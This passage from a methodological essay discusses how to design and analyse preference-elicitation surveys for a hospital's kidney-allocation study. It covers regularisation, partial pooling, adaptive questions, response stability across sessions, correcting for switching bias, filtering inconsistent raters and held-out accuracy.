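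The Moral Machine has more features than answers per visitor, so some list of weights fits almost any set of answers a visitor gives. Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless fitted a separate model to each of the 1.3 million visitors and averaged the results. They conceded that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models, but expected much of the noise to cancel out in the average.

The usual penalty on large weights amounts to a prior, an assumption about which weights are plausible before anyone has answered. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. It subtracts β²/(2τ²) from the logarithm of the likelihood for each weight β, so a large weight must improve the fit to the answers enough to offset its penalty. Another penalty, which David Firth proposed in 1993, doesn't require the researcher to pick a τ. *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger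 and Heinze, 2019) explains that, for a two-by-two table of counts, Firth's penalty amounts to adding half an observation to each cell.

The table below shows how these penalties affect the model's predictions in the simplest case, where the two patients in each pair differ only in years of life gained, and always by the same amount. Each figure is how often the model predicts the participant would pick the patient with more years to gain.

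| Picked the patient with more years | No penalty | Firth's penalty | Prior with τ = 2 | Prior with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times out of 8 | 88% | 83% | 83% | 74% |
| 8 times out of 8 | 100% | 94% | 92% | 81% |
| 80 times out of 80 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 96% |

Without a penalty, changing one answer out of eight can move the weight from 1.95 to infinity. Any penalty keeps the weight finite, but after eight answers the prediction ranges from 81% to 94% depending on which penalty the researcher assumes. After 80 answers, the choice of penalty matters much less. A study with few answers per person should therefore report its individual weights under at least two penalties.

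Šinkovec and colleagues note that small samples tend to make the weights too large and unstable even when they are finite, and the software doesn't always give a warning. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* suggests checking the standard errors, since an extremely large one on any weight is a sign of separation.

A researcher might prefer to keep collecting data until the problem goes away. Šinkovec and colleagues compared this approach with Firth's penalty in 72 simulated situations typical of medical research. In some situations, collecting enough data took an average of nearly 12 times the original sample. Once they accounted for the extra data, the penalty was more efficient in all but four situations. The penalty did badly when samples were very small and effects very strong, because it pulled the estimates too far towards zero. In a preference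 study, collecting more data would mean questioning people until they broke their own rule, and the most consistent participants might never do so.

### Twenty simulated voters

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how many comparisons a group of the hospital's size needs. They simulated 20 voters and gave each one a weight for each of ten features. The weights varied around a shared average with a standard deviation of 1. For each comparison, the simulation drew two options at random, added random variation to each option's appeal, and had the voter pick the option with the higher resulting appeal. The researchers then fitted a model to each voter's answers.

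To test the fitted models, the researchers drew sets of five options and used the Borda rule to find each set's winner twice, once with the voters' true weights and once with the fitted ones. The two winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Both figures are averages over 50 runs of 100 sets. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers also varied the settings one at a time.

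| Setting | 30 comparisons each | 100 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, five options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Three options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These results are a best case because the simulated voters follow exactly the kind of model that the researchers fit to them. They consider only a weighted sum of features, and they never tire or change their minds. They are also very decisive, picking the option with the higher typical appeal about 94% of the time with these settings. The simulation also leaves out any error from who takes part, because the correct answer is always the true choice of the same 20 or 40 voters.

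The percentages also measure how often the group's choice was right, not how accurate anyone's weights were. In the row with 20 features, the number of features is more than half of 30, so a rule that fits every answer almost certainly exists for nearly every voter, and their best-fitting weights are infinite. The group's winner was still right three times out of four, because a collective choice among five options depends on the rough direction of each voter's preferences, and individual errors partly cancel. That result gives a hospital no reason to think it could accurately tell a surgeon how much weight she gives to dependants.

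Noothigattu and colleagues cite the food donation study as evidence from real individuals. They report that many of its participants answered as many as 100 comparisons (later work on the data uses 45 from each) and that the individual models predicted choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This accuracy is encouraging, but it comes from a few dozen well-informed people who took unusual care.

### Dividing 600 answers

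The hospital's 600 answers could come from 20 people who answer 30 questions each or from 60 people who answer ten. The estimate of the average weight has two sources of error. People differ, so the average depends on who happens to take part, and each person's own weight is uncertain. If the variance between people is 1 and the estimation variance per person is 6/m, the variance of the average over n people is

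(1 + 6/m) / n

For 20 people with 30 answers each, this is 1.2/20 = 0.06. For 60 people with 10 answers each, it is 1.6/60, or about 0.027. With the total fixed at 600 answers, the formula simplifies to (m + 6)/600, so every extra question per person makes the average less precise.

| People × answers each | Variance of the average weight | Estimation variance for one person | Share of the variation between fitted weights that is real |
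|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 0.177 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 20 × 30 | 0.060 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 60 × 10 | 0.027 | 0.60 | 63% |
| 120 × 5 | 0.018 | 1.20 | 45% |

Asking each person fewer questions makes the hospital's estimates of individual weights less accurate, as the last two columns show. With ten answers per person, over a third of the apparent disagreement among staff is estimation error. With five, it is more than half, so a chart of everyone's weights would mostly show noise.

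The right division also depends on the target population. If the 20 people are the whole transplant committee, the study doesn't need to estimate anyone else's views, so the variance between people doesn't add to the error. The variance of the estimated average weight is then 0.2/20 = 0.01, and the only way to reduce it is to ask the members more questions.

The formula makes very short questionnaires look better than they are. It treats estimation error as 6/m however small m gets, but a rule with five weights can always fit five answers perfectly (leaving aside ties and duplicated questions), so the fitted weights would be infinite for all 120 people in the bottom row. Ten answers are also risky, because fitted weights tend to be too large when there are only slightly more answers than weights. Averaging over more people doesn't remove this error, because it is in the same direction for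 everyone. A pooled model avoids the problem and can use even a single answer per person. However, it treats disagreement between people as if it were inconsistency, so its weights are usually smaller than the average of the individual weights.

The formula also leaves out the time and effort needed to recruit and prepare each person. Participants have to read the instructions and get used to the screen before their answers are very useful. If this takes as long as answering c questions, the most efficient number of questions per person for estimating the average is √(6c). At the kidney exchange study's pace of 15 seconds per question, a four-minute introduction takes as long as 16 questions, so the best number is about ten. If recruiting a busy surgeon takes as much effort as 100 questions, the best number rises to about 24.

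### Partial pooling

An individual model ignores what colleagues said, and a pooled model ignores who said what. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each person's weights partly from their own answers and partly from the group's. The calculation starts with a separate estimate for each person. The researcher then finds the group's average weight and how much people really differ, by subtracting the variation that estimation error alone would produce. Finally, each person's estimate moves towards the average:

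partly pooled weight = k × own estimate + (1 − k) × group average

k = variance between people / (variance between people + estimation variance)

With the hospital's numbers, k is m/(m + 6). If the group's average weight on dependants is 0.5 and a nurse's own answers suggest 2.5, her partly pooled weight is 2.2 after 30 answers, 1.75 after ten and 1.4 after five. In practice, software does all these calculations at once, so it can include people whose weights would be infinite if estimated separately.

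For someone drawn at random from the staff, this reduces the expected squared error from 6/m to 6/(m + 6). Information about the group therefore reduces the error as much as six more answers from each person would. This helps a lot when people have answered five questions, but only a little when they have answered a hundred.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tried partial pooling on data from the Moral Machine. For visitors who had completed a session of 13 dilemmas, they fitted the model to the first eight answers and predicted the other five. To simplify the problem, they replaced the characters and circumstances in each dilemma with 18 features that were more abstract, such as being old or being a doctor. Their model also estimated which weights are correlated. Someone who cares a lot about infants probably cares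 about pregnant women too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

The researchers repeated the test with groups of 4 to 128 visitors. The partly pooled model predicted better as the group grew, even though it still had only eight answers from each person. Separate individual models didn't improve, since they don't use other people's answers. The partly pooled model also did better than a single pooled model with the same features, so eight answers were enough to reveal something about the individual. The result is more impressive because the visitors in each group were chosen at random and had nothing in particular in common.

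The drawback of partial pooling is that it pulls estimates for unusual people towards the average. The nurse in the example might have a true weight of 2.5, and after ten answers the method would still estimate it at about 1.75 on average. In the idealised case where 6/m holds, ten answers each would on average give a worse estimate with pooling than without it for anyone whose true weight is more than 1.6 standard deviations from the average. If weights follow a bell curve, this is about one person in nine. An average accuracy like the one Kim and colleagues report can rise while predictions for these people get worse. Giving known groups, such as dialysis nurses, their own average can partly fix this, but the study must include enough people from each group to estimate it.

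Wider evidence also indicates that unusual people are harder to model. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting how individuals rate texts on 46 datasets. Within a dataset, prediction errors were larger for people who disagreed more with other raters. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added 0.025 to the squared error (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033), on a scale where the full range of ratings is 1. On a 100-point scale, this would raise a typical error of 25 points to about 30. The number of ratings a person had given made no detectable difference (the estimated effect of giving fewer was 0.001, with an interval that included zero).

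Lowmanstone and colleagues' result doesn't show that 10 questions are as good as 100. They compared people who happened to give more or fewer ratings, who may also differ in other ways, and didn't test the effect of removing some of a person's ratings. Most of the methods also use other people's ratings, so they can predict a typical person well from very few answers, as partial pooling can. Careless raters disagree with others too, and no method could predict them well, so the result doesn't separate unusual values from inattention. The data were also ratings of text, not choices between options. Still, the result is consistent with partial pooling, which loses the most accuracy for the people furthest from the average.

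### Choosing each question from earlier answers

Random questions waste some of a participant's time. If earlier answers show that someone puts great weight on life-years, they will probably choose a patient who would gain 20 more years than the other. Adaptive methods, also called active learning, use the answers so far to pick the next pair, usually one whose outcome is hard to predict. If the two options in every question were equally likely to be chosen, and the differences between them stayed the same size, the variance of a weight would fall from 6/m to 4/m, and 20 questions would give an estimate as precise as 30 random ones.

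*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested one such method on people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants compared policies for allocating critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers generated 25 policies and used British data from spring and summer 2020 to estimate each one's results, such as life-years saved and survival rates by age group. Their method keeps track of all the weights compatible with a person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency. It then picks the question that allows the best recommendation in the worst case, where both the person's answer and their true weights, among those still possible, are the least favourable.

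Each of the 193 people in the final analysis answered a set of ten adaptive questions and a set of ten random ones, with three short puzzles in between to clear their minds. Which set came first was decided by chance. The computer recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the participant chose between the two. The session took six and a half minutes on average. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the recommendation based on adaptive questions and 61 chose the other, a difference too large to put down to chance. The researchers detected no effect of the order of the sets.

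The design is strong because each person judged both methods, and the final question tested the recommendations directly. But about four in ten of those with a preference favoured the recommendation from the random questions. Johnston and colleagues also don't claim that either recommendation was a participant's favourite among the 25. And a method that finds a good policy for someone may still produce inaccurate weights, because it drops questions about trade-offs that wouldn't change the recommendation.

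Adaptive methods use earlier answers to choose the next question, so they work less well if those answers are misleading. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared random questions with two adaptive methods, using simulated people who broke the usual assumptions in various ways. One of the adaptive methods was Bayesian, meaning that it keeps a probability distribution over possible preferences. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions.

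In one set of simulations, people changed their preferences partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. For example, when people simplified their rule after ten questions, it was outperforming random questions again within another ten. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

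The Bayesian method's advantage also depended on the type of inconsistency. It lasted when people had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes between close options, and it nearly disappeared when the weights varied from one question to the next. Adaptive questions helped little when people used a rule very different from the fitted model, such as a series of if-then conditions, or relied on several features that the study had left out.

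Keswani and colleagues used only simulated people, so their results show when adaptive questions can fail but not how often they do. The hospital's study is a fairly favourable case, with five features and a single session. A cautious design would give everyone the same 10 random questions and then 20 adaptive ones. The shared questions would show where staff disagree. The design would also include some extra random questions, kept out of the fitting, to test each model fairly. Adaptive questions are chosen to be hard to predict, so testing on them would make a model's accuracy look too low.

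### Longer sessions

The simplest way to get more answers from each person is to ask for more of their time. At 15 seconds per question, 60 questions take 15 minutes and 100 take 25. But tired people may answer carelessly or fall back on a simpler rule, such as looking only at life-years. Careless answers make all the weights smaller, while a simpler rule makes one weight too large and the others too small, so researchers could mistake this effect of fatigue for a firm moral view.

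Research on choice surveys suggests that asking each person more questions may do little harm to the quality of their answers. In 1994 Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found that answers to a transport survey became more erratic as it went on, a result researchers often cited as a reason to keep surveys short. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not Bored Yet*, looked for the same pattern in more surveys and found no clear sign of it in any. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018), in *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, had people complete up to 30 choices and found detectable but small increases in careless answering.

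Thirty questions are therefore probably safe, at least for people who are paid to answer. There is less evidence about asking 100 questions, and none of these surveys were about who should get a kidney. The repeated kidney studies used 60 questions per session, but Boerstler and colleagues spread their sessions over several days.

Researchers can check for fatigue in their data. If each person sees the questions in a different random order, tiredness won't always affect the same pairs, and researchers can compare how well a model predicts early and late answers. They can also compare the weights from the two halves of a session, although with 15 answers in each half only a pooled model will be precise enough. Response times are a cruder guide. Johnston and colleagues removed participants who averaged under three seconds per question, but noted that people naturally speed up as they learn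 the layout.

If the hospital asked each person 60 questions instead of 30, the estimation variance for each person would halve, from 0.2 to 0.1. Two sessions of 30 questions on different days would be better than one sitting, because they would limit fatigue and let the hospital check whether a person's answers change between sessions.

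## Testing whether people give the same answer twice

A second session roughly doubles the demand on hospital staff, so it has to reveal something that a longer first session can't. If one surgeon always picks Patient A over Patient B and another picks A six times out of ten, both will probably pick A on any one day, and their records will look the same. Repeating the question twenty minutes later may show that the second surgeon wavers, but it won't show whether a passing mood affected the answers. A nurse who has spent the morning with a patient's frail parents may give elderly dependants extra weight in all 30 answers and still be consistent throughout the session.

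### Building repeats into a questionnaire

In the second of the two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, each session of 60 questions contained 46 random pairs, two attention checks and six fixed pairs that appeared twice each. Shuffling the patients' sides hides the repeats and also helps detect people who always click the left-hand patient. They would look perfectly consistent if the sides never changed, but with shuffling they pick each patient about half the time.

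The choice of questions matters as much as the shuffling. Boerstler and colleagues wrote three pairs on which they expected nearly everyone to agree and three on which they expected a split. For the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues first tested 17 candidate pairs on 67 people and kept six with very different levels of agreement. Seven of the eight features favoured one patient in the easiest pair, while four favoured each patient in the hardest.

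A hand-picked range like this shows where people waver, but the overall average is fairly arbitrary because adding another easy pair would raise it. If the hospital wants to know how well any model could predict its staff's answers, it should draw some of the repeated pairs at random, the same way it draws the ordinary questions.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the ratings that companies use to train chatbots, recommends repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. It also says that judging one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. That percentage suits someone who rates hundreds of items, but 5% of the hospital's 30 questions is only one or two repeats, too few to judge one person's consistency.

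A small study can still measure the consistency of the group. If all 20 staff answer the same six pairs in two sessions, the hospital can check 120 repeated answers for matches. If three quarters match, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's results resemble each other. For a single nurse with six repeats, the margin is about 35 points, which is too wide to tell whether she is consistent.

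### A measure with a high floor

Boerstler and colleagues define response stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match that person's more frequent answer. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who guesses at random ten times scores 62% on average, because the guesses split evenly only about a quarter of the time.

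The stability expected from guessing falls as the number of presentations rises, from 75% for two to 66% for six and 59% for 20. A result of 80% is therefore little more than guessing would produce if each question was asked twice, but clear evidence of a preference if it was asked 20 times. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how often two answers to the same question match, which averages 50% for guessing no matter how many times the question is asked.

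Neither measure depends on the order of the answers. A person who answers A five times and then B five times scores 50% for stability, as does a person who alternates between the two, even though the first may have changed their mind and the second may never have had a settled preference.

### What the kidney studies found

In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, average stability was 99.0–99.6% on the three easy pairs and 85.8–87.9% on the three that divided people. In the first study, only one of the three pairs meant to be controversial divided people, and its average stability was 89.7%. The paper's abstract reports instability of around 10–18% on controversial questions, but its tables show 10–14%.

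Guessing over 20 presentations would give 59%, so most people had some preference even on the hardest questions. But people varied widely. Only five of the 52 people in the second analysis never changed an answer to any repeated pair, while a few scored between 50% and 60% on a controversial pair and may have been guessing.

Careless clicking is unlikely to explain the inconsistent answers. After each choice in the second study, participants had to confirm which patient they were about to give the kidney to, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On controversial pairs, they also took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one case).

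The better explanation is that people are less consistent when the two patients seem about equally deserving to them. On controversial pairs, stability rose with the gap in utility between the patients, calculated from each participant's own fitted weights (a rank correlation of 0.54). This test is slightly circular because the repeated answers helped determine the weights, but Keswani and colleagues fitted the weights only to questions that weren't repeated and still found lower stability when the utilities were close. The logistic model predicts this pattern. Under that model, picking A 85% of the time means that A's utility is about 1.7 higher than B's.

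The main advantage of the later study is its size. Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 people who had completed at least three valid sessions, usually about two days apart. They say the earlier samples had fewer than 50 people, which is true of the first (19 after exclusions) but not the second (52). In their own study, participants gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question.

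Both teams also fitted a separate model to each session and checked whether one person's models agreed. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. Most of the disagreement probably came from fitting the models. When the researchers simulated a participant who always followed a fixed rule, the models from different sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time, because 60 answers aren't enough to recover a rule exactly.

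Models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, about six points less than models of the same person. Boerstler and colleagues found the small difference surprising. But they fitted the between-person models to all of each participant's sessions, and the within-person models to one session at a time. The single-session models contain more estimation error, so the true difference is probably larger than these figures suggest.

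Keswani and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their session models were more or less stable than the median. Both were more stable for 147 people, and both were less stable for 153. Another 49 people had more stable answers but less stable models, and 55 had the reverse. A median split puts about half the participants on the less stable side of each measure, however stable people are overall, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is.

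The groups do differ in how well models predict their answers. With a neural network trained on each person's own answers, the error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one, or 16 extra mistakes in every 100 predictions. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was only 0.05, but that model made more mistakes than the individual networks in all four groups.

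Some of the 0.16 follows from arithmetic. If one group departs from its usual answers 5% of the time and another 20%, even a perfect model of those usual answers will make 15 more mistakes per 100 in the second group. The change in error over time is more informative. Keswani and colleagues trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, error clearly rose with time since the training session in three cases out of four. Random switching would cause as many mistakes the next day as ten days later, so the rise suggests a lasting change, such as new priorities or growing boredom with the task.

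### Who comes back

All these figures describe people who kept returning. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the larger study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 (29%) had at least three valid sessions and 132 (9%) had all five. In the earlier studies, 17 of 30 and 29 of 82 answered all 600 questions. People who finish are probably more careful than people who drop out. If so, the general public's answers are less stable than those measured here. But the bias could run the other way if people who agonised over every patient were the first to give up.

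Researchers can partly check whether the people who return differ from those who drop out. In *The Prostate Care Questionnaire for Carers (PCQ-C)*, the 92 carers (43.8%) who returned a second questionnaire did not differ significantly from the other carers in age, health, ethnic group or employment. But people who are alike in these ways can still hold different views. It is better to compare answers from the first session, which exist for everyone who later dropped out. Background questions also have to come early. Keswani and colleagues asked about education, religion and politics only at the end of the fifth session, so there is no way to tell whether the people who left differed on these.

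If the hospital's staff returned at the same rate as those 404 participants, about six of the 20 would come back. The 120 pairs of answers would shrink to 36, and the margin of error would grow from 8 points to 14. Researchers running a small study should therefore arrange the second session before the first one starts, ideally during paid working hours.

### What a 15% chance of switching does

Suppose everyone has a usual answer to each question and departs from it at random with probability e. Two sessions match if the person gives the usual answer both times or departs from it both times, which has a probability of

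(1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

At e = 0.15 this is 74.5%. A model that knows every usual answer is right whenever the person gives it, so its accuracy can't average more than 1 − e, or 85%. And if a share p of the population usually favours A, the share who pick A on a given day is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p = 0.70, this is 0.595 + 0.045 = 0.64, so a 70% majority appears as 64%.

| Chance of departing from usual answer | Two sessions match | Best possible accuracy | A 70% majority appears as |
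|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 95% | 68% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% | 66% |
| 15% | 74.5% | 85% | 64% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% | 62% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% | 58% |

The table helps compare studies that report different measures. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) found that people who faced the same choice twice within moments picked the same option about 75% of the time. This figure and the 86% stability in the kidney research both correspond to a switching rate of about 15%. The 75% figure comes from repeating eight published political science studies with 9,472 respondents.

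Other retests have found rates both above and below this. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (2025), people compared being dead with living in the worst health state described by a questionnaire, and about 83% of their choices were the same when they were asked again later. The figure was 70.8% in *Experience and rationality under risk*, where the researchers deliberately repeated choices between options that a person found almost equally good. Judgements with a more factual answer are steadier. When raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored the similarity of two chatbot replies on a five-point scale, all their repeat scores were within one point of the original.

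The ceiling on accuracy depends on the questions as well as the people. If most test questions are easy, people may switch answers only 3% of the time on average, and a model can reach 97%. A model that scores 84% on hard pairs may therefore be close to the best possible score, while one that scores 89% on easy pairs still has room to improve. The ceiling also assumes that nothing in the data predicts when people will depart from their usual answers. If people are harsher late in the evening, a model that uses the time of day could do better.

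A model can in principle predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an updated account of the 1,052 interviewed Americans, reports that people repeated 79.5% of their own survey answers after two weeks. The best simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers, or 75.2% with extra training on other participants' responses to the same questions. A retest compares two noisy answers, whereas a good model's prediction of someone's usual answer is compared with only one. If a question has two options and people give their usual answer 85% of the time, they match themselves 74.5% of the time, but a model could be right 85% of the time. The survey questions often had more than two options, so these exact numbers don't carry over, but a model could still in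 principle do better than 79.5%.

The shrinking majority is the more serious problem for a study of collective values. Random errors in a two-way choice don't cancel out as errors in measuring weight do, because more people can switch out of the majority than into it. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of 64% more precise but wouldn't correct it.

Clayton and colleagues estimate the switching rate from repeated questions and use it to undo the bias. In the simple case above, the corrected share is

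(observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

which turns 64% back into 70%. The correction needs little extra data, and projoint's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, the guide to a free software package, describes doing it with a single repeated question. Clayton and colleagues note that corrected results are often stronger but sometimes weaker, and that an effect can even change sign.

In a small study, the correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 12 of the hospital's 20 staff favour an option and the switching rate is 15%. The corrected share is 64% instead of 60%, but the 95% interval widens from 39–78% to 34–90%, even if the hospital knows the switching rate exactly. The simple formula also assumes that both sides switch equally often, so it gives the wrong answer if the people who favour B are less sure than the people who favour A.

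### Noise, change or no preference

These calculations treat switching as noise around a usual answer, as people who fit choice models usually do. This works well for some purposes. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, only 57.9% of choices matched when a question came up again, yet the overall share choosing each option changed by no more than about four percentage points. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol for a mixed methods Person Trade Off*, the plan for a study of how people value health gains for children, argues that individual consistency matters less to a decision maker than whether a repeat of the study would reach the same overall finding.

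That is reasonable if the target is a population average, though a repeat study would produce the same shrunken 64%. It is much less reasonable if the hospital wants to model individual surgeons, or if people are changing their minds.

Keswani and colleagues take the possibility of real change seriously. They found that participants with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on and put more weight on the one that mattered most to them. These people may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts, which would favor the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues concede that no one can tell which from records of choices, and they call for studies that also collect people's reasons. The hospital could show staff two of their own conflicting answers and ask which one they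 stand by, and why.

Keswani and colleagues report that "model shift" grew strongly across sessions in the least stable group, but this is weaker evidence of changing priorities than the group's rising prediction error. Model shift adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can never fall. It would grow even for someone with fixed priorities, because a model fitted to 60 answers comes out a little different each time.

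Ghafouri and colleagues argue, more radically, that some answers don't reflect a preference at all. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again. He used the term non-attitudes for answers from people who have no opinion but give one anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from constructed preferences, the psychologist Paul Slovic's term for judgements that people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference contains some information about a person's values, but it may change if the question is reworded.

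Ghafouri and colleagues report that one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to much the same request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

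They also classified 44 cases in which someone had given identical content clearly different scores. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences and 9% mistakes, such as not reading the reply. The one remaining case was a real but unsettled view. These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only inconsistent scores. The categories also depend on their sense of what a person could plausibly have an opinion about. Inconsistent scores on a greeting are a poor guide to how people think about kidneys, because a greeting involves few of their values.

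If most participants in the kidney study had no preference and answered at random, their answers wouldn't have been 99% stable on easy pairs and 86% stable on hard ones. But constructed preferences could also produce stable answers, because the same wording may lead a person to construct the same answer every time. To test for that, a study has to repeat some questions in different words. For example, the hospital could describe a patient as "unable to work" in one session and "able to work 0 hours a week" in the next.

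People can also change their answers because they are indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick a different one each day while following a consistent principle. A forced choice hides this indifference, which an option such as "I have no preference" would reveal.

### Filtering out inconsistent people

If some answers are noise, an obvious remedy is to remove the people who give them. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the less consistent raters in one dataset, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

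The dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't base their filter on repeated questions. Instead, they had language models sort the prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each rater, they divided how much the scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A ratio near 0 counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 as no better than random.

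This is a questionable test of consistency, because the prompts within a theme aren't equally harmful. Li and colleagues generated them at 11 levels, from benign to clearly dangerous, and chose mostly borderline ones. If every theme contains a similar mixture, a rater who ignores the topic and judges each prompt by how dangerous it is will give scores that vary as much within a theme as across the whole set. This rater's ratio would be about 1, and the filter would remove them. A rater who gives 90 to anything involving children and 20 to anything involving money, whatever the prompt asks for, would get a ratio of 0 and pass the filter.

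The headline figure of 18.6% may come from adding two separate counts. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, which is 18.7% of 150.

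The comparison also lacks a baseline, because removing any half of the raters will flip some close verdicts. If 55 out of 100 people call a prompt harmful, a random half of them will have a majority the other way more than one time in ten, and Li and colleagues chose prompts on which people were likely to disagree. To show that consistency matters, the researchers would need to remove random halves many times and find that this flips fewer verdicts than their filter did.

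It is therefore still unclear whether the filter removes noise or people with real opinions, but there are signs that it removes a point of view. Raters with higher ratios were systematically more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a reason to worry about including them, but excluding them is equally worrying because leniency is one of the opinions the ratings are meant to measure. Age, gender, education and politics barely predicted the ratio, so the filter doesn't seem to exclude any demographic group disproportionately. But Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, so at least some of the leniency reflects raters' backgrounds rather than carelessness.

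In the kidney data, even a filter based on truly repeated questions would favour some ways of thinking over others. Keswani and colleagues found that people who used more features gave less stable answers. Someone who looks only at life-years can easily apply the same rule again, while someone who weighs eight considerations faces more close calls. Keeping only the stable half of the participants would give cleaner data, but it would also make the group's values look simpler than they are.

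Another approach is to remove uncertain answers instead of people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared chatbot replies that did or didn't draw on personal information about them, and ten of them repeated the task three days later. They chose the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then kept only the strong preferences, 291 of 673. A difference in this direction makes sense, but this one is based on 75 comparisons from ten people and could easily be chance. Because the slight preferences were dropped, it is also unknown how well the finished model handles replies that people find almost equally good.

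Those answers are the least stable but also the most informative, so the hospital would do better to keep them and ask the same questions again. It could then report its results with all staff included, without the least consistent staff, and without the same number of staff chosen at random.

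## Deciding what the fitted weights say about values

Suppose the hospital fits a model to one nurse's 30 answers, and the weight on elderly dependants is 0.40. The hospital could report that the model predicts her choices, that she decides by giving a patient 0.40 points per elderly dependant, or that she values people who look after elderly relatives. Each claim needs evidence that the one before it doesn't. To show that the model predicts her choices, the hospital needs it to correctly predict answers that weren't used to fit it. To show how she decides, the hospital also has to rule out other rules that predict equally well. To show what she values, it also needs to know her reasons, because people can follow the same rule for different reasons.

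### Predicting answers the model hasn't seen

A model with five weights can fit some of the chance variation in 24 answers along with the preferences behind them, so testing it on those same answers overstates its accuracy. Researchers therefore leave some answers out of the fitting and test the model on those. The share it predicts correctly is its held-out accuracy.

If the hospital fits the nurse's model to 24 of her answers and the model correctly predicts five of the other six, its held-out accuracy is 83%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 44% to 97%. Random guessing would get at least five of six right 11% of the time, so about two of the twenty staff would have models this accurate even if no model predicted better than chance.

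Cross-validation makes better use of the answers. The hospital splits the 30 answers into five groups of six, predicts each group from the other 24 answers, and counts the correct predictions. With 25 correct out of 30, the interval narrows to about 66% to 93%. Copies of a repeated question should go into the same group, or the model will be tested on a question that was also used to fit it.

The average accuracy over the whole group is more precise. If the twenty models together predict 100 of 120 held-out answers, the interval is about 76% to 89%, or a little wider if the hospital resamples whole people. A study of this size can therefore estimate how well individual models work on average, but it can't establish that any particular model works well.

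Whether 83% is good depends on what simpler predictions achieve. Tossing a coin gets 50%. Using a single feature can do much better. Suppose the nurse's true weight on life-years is twice each of her other four weights, and the differences between patients are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Two weighted rules then pick the same patient with probability

1 − (angle between the two lists of weights) / 180°

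A rule that uses only life-years is at a 45° angle to her own rule, so the two agree 75% of the time. A rule that weights all five features equally is at an angle of about 18° and agrees with hers 90% of the time. A model can therefore be wrong by a factor of two about the relative weight of the feature that matters most to her and still predict nine out of ten of her choices.

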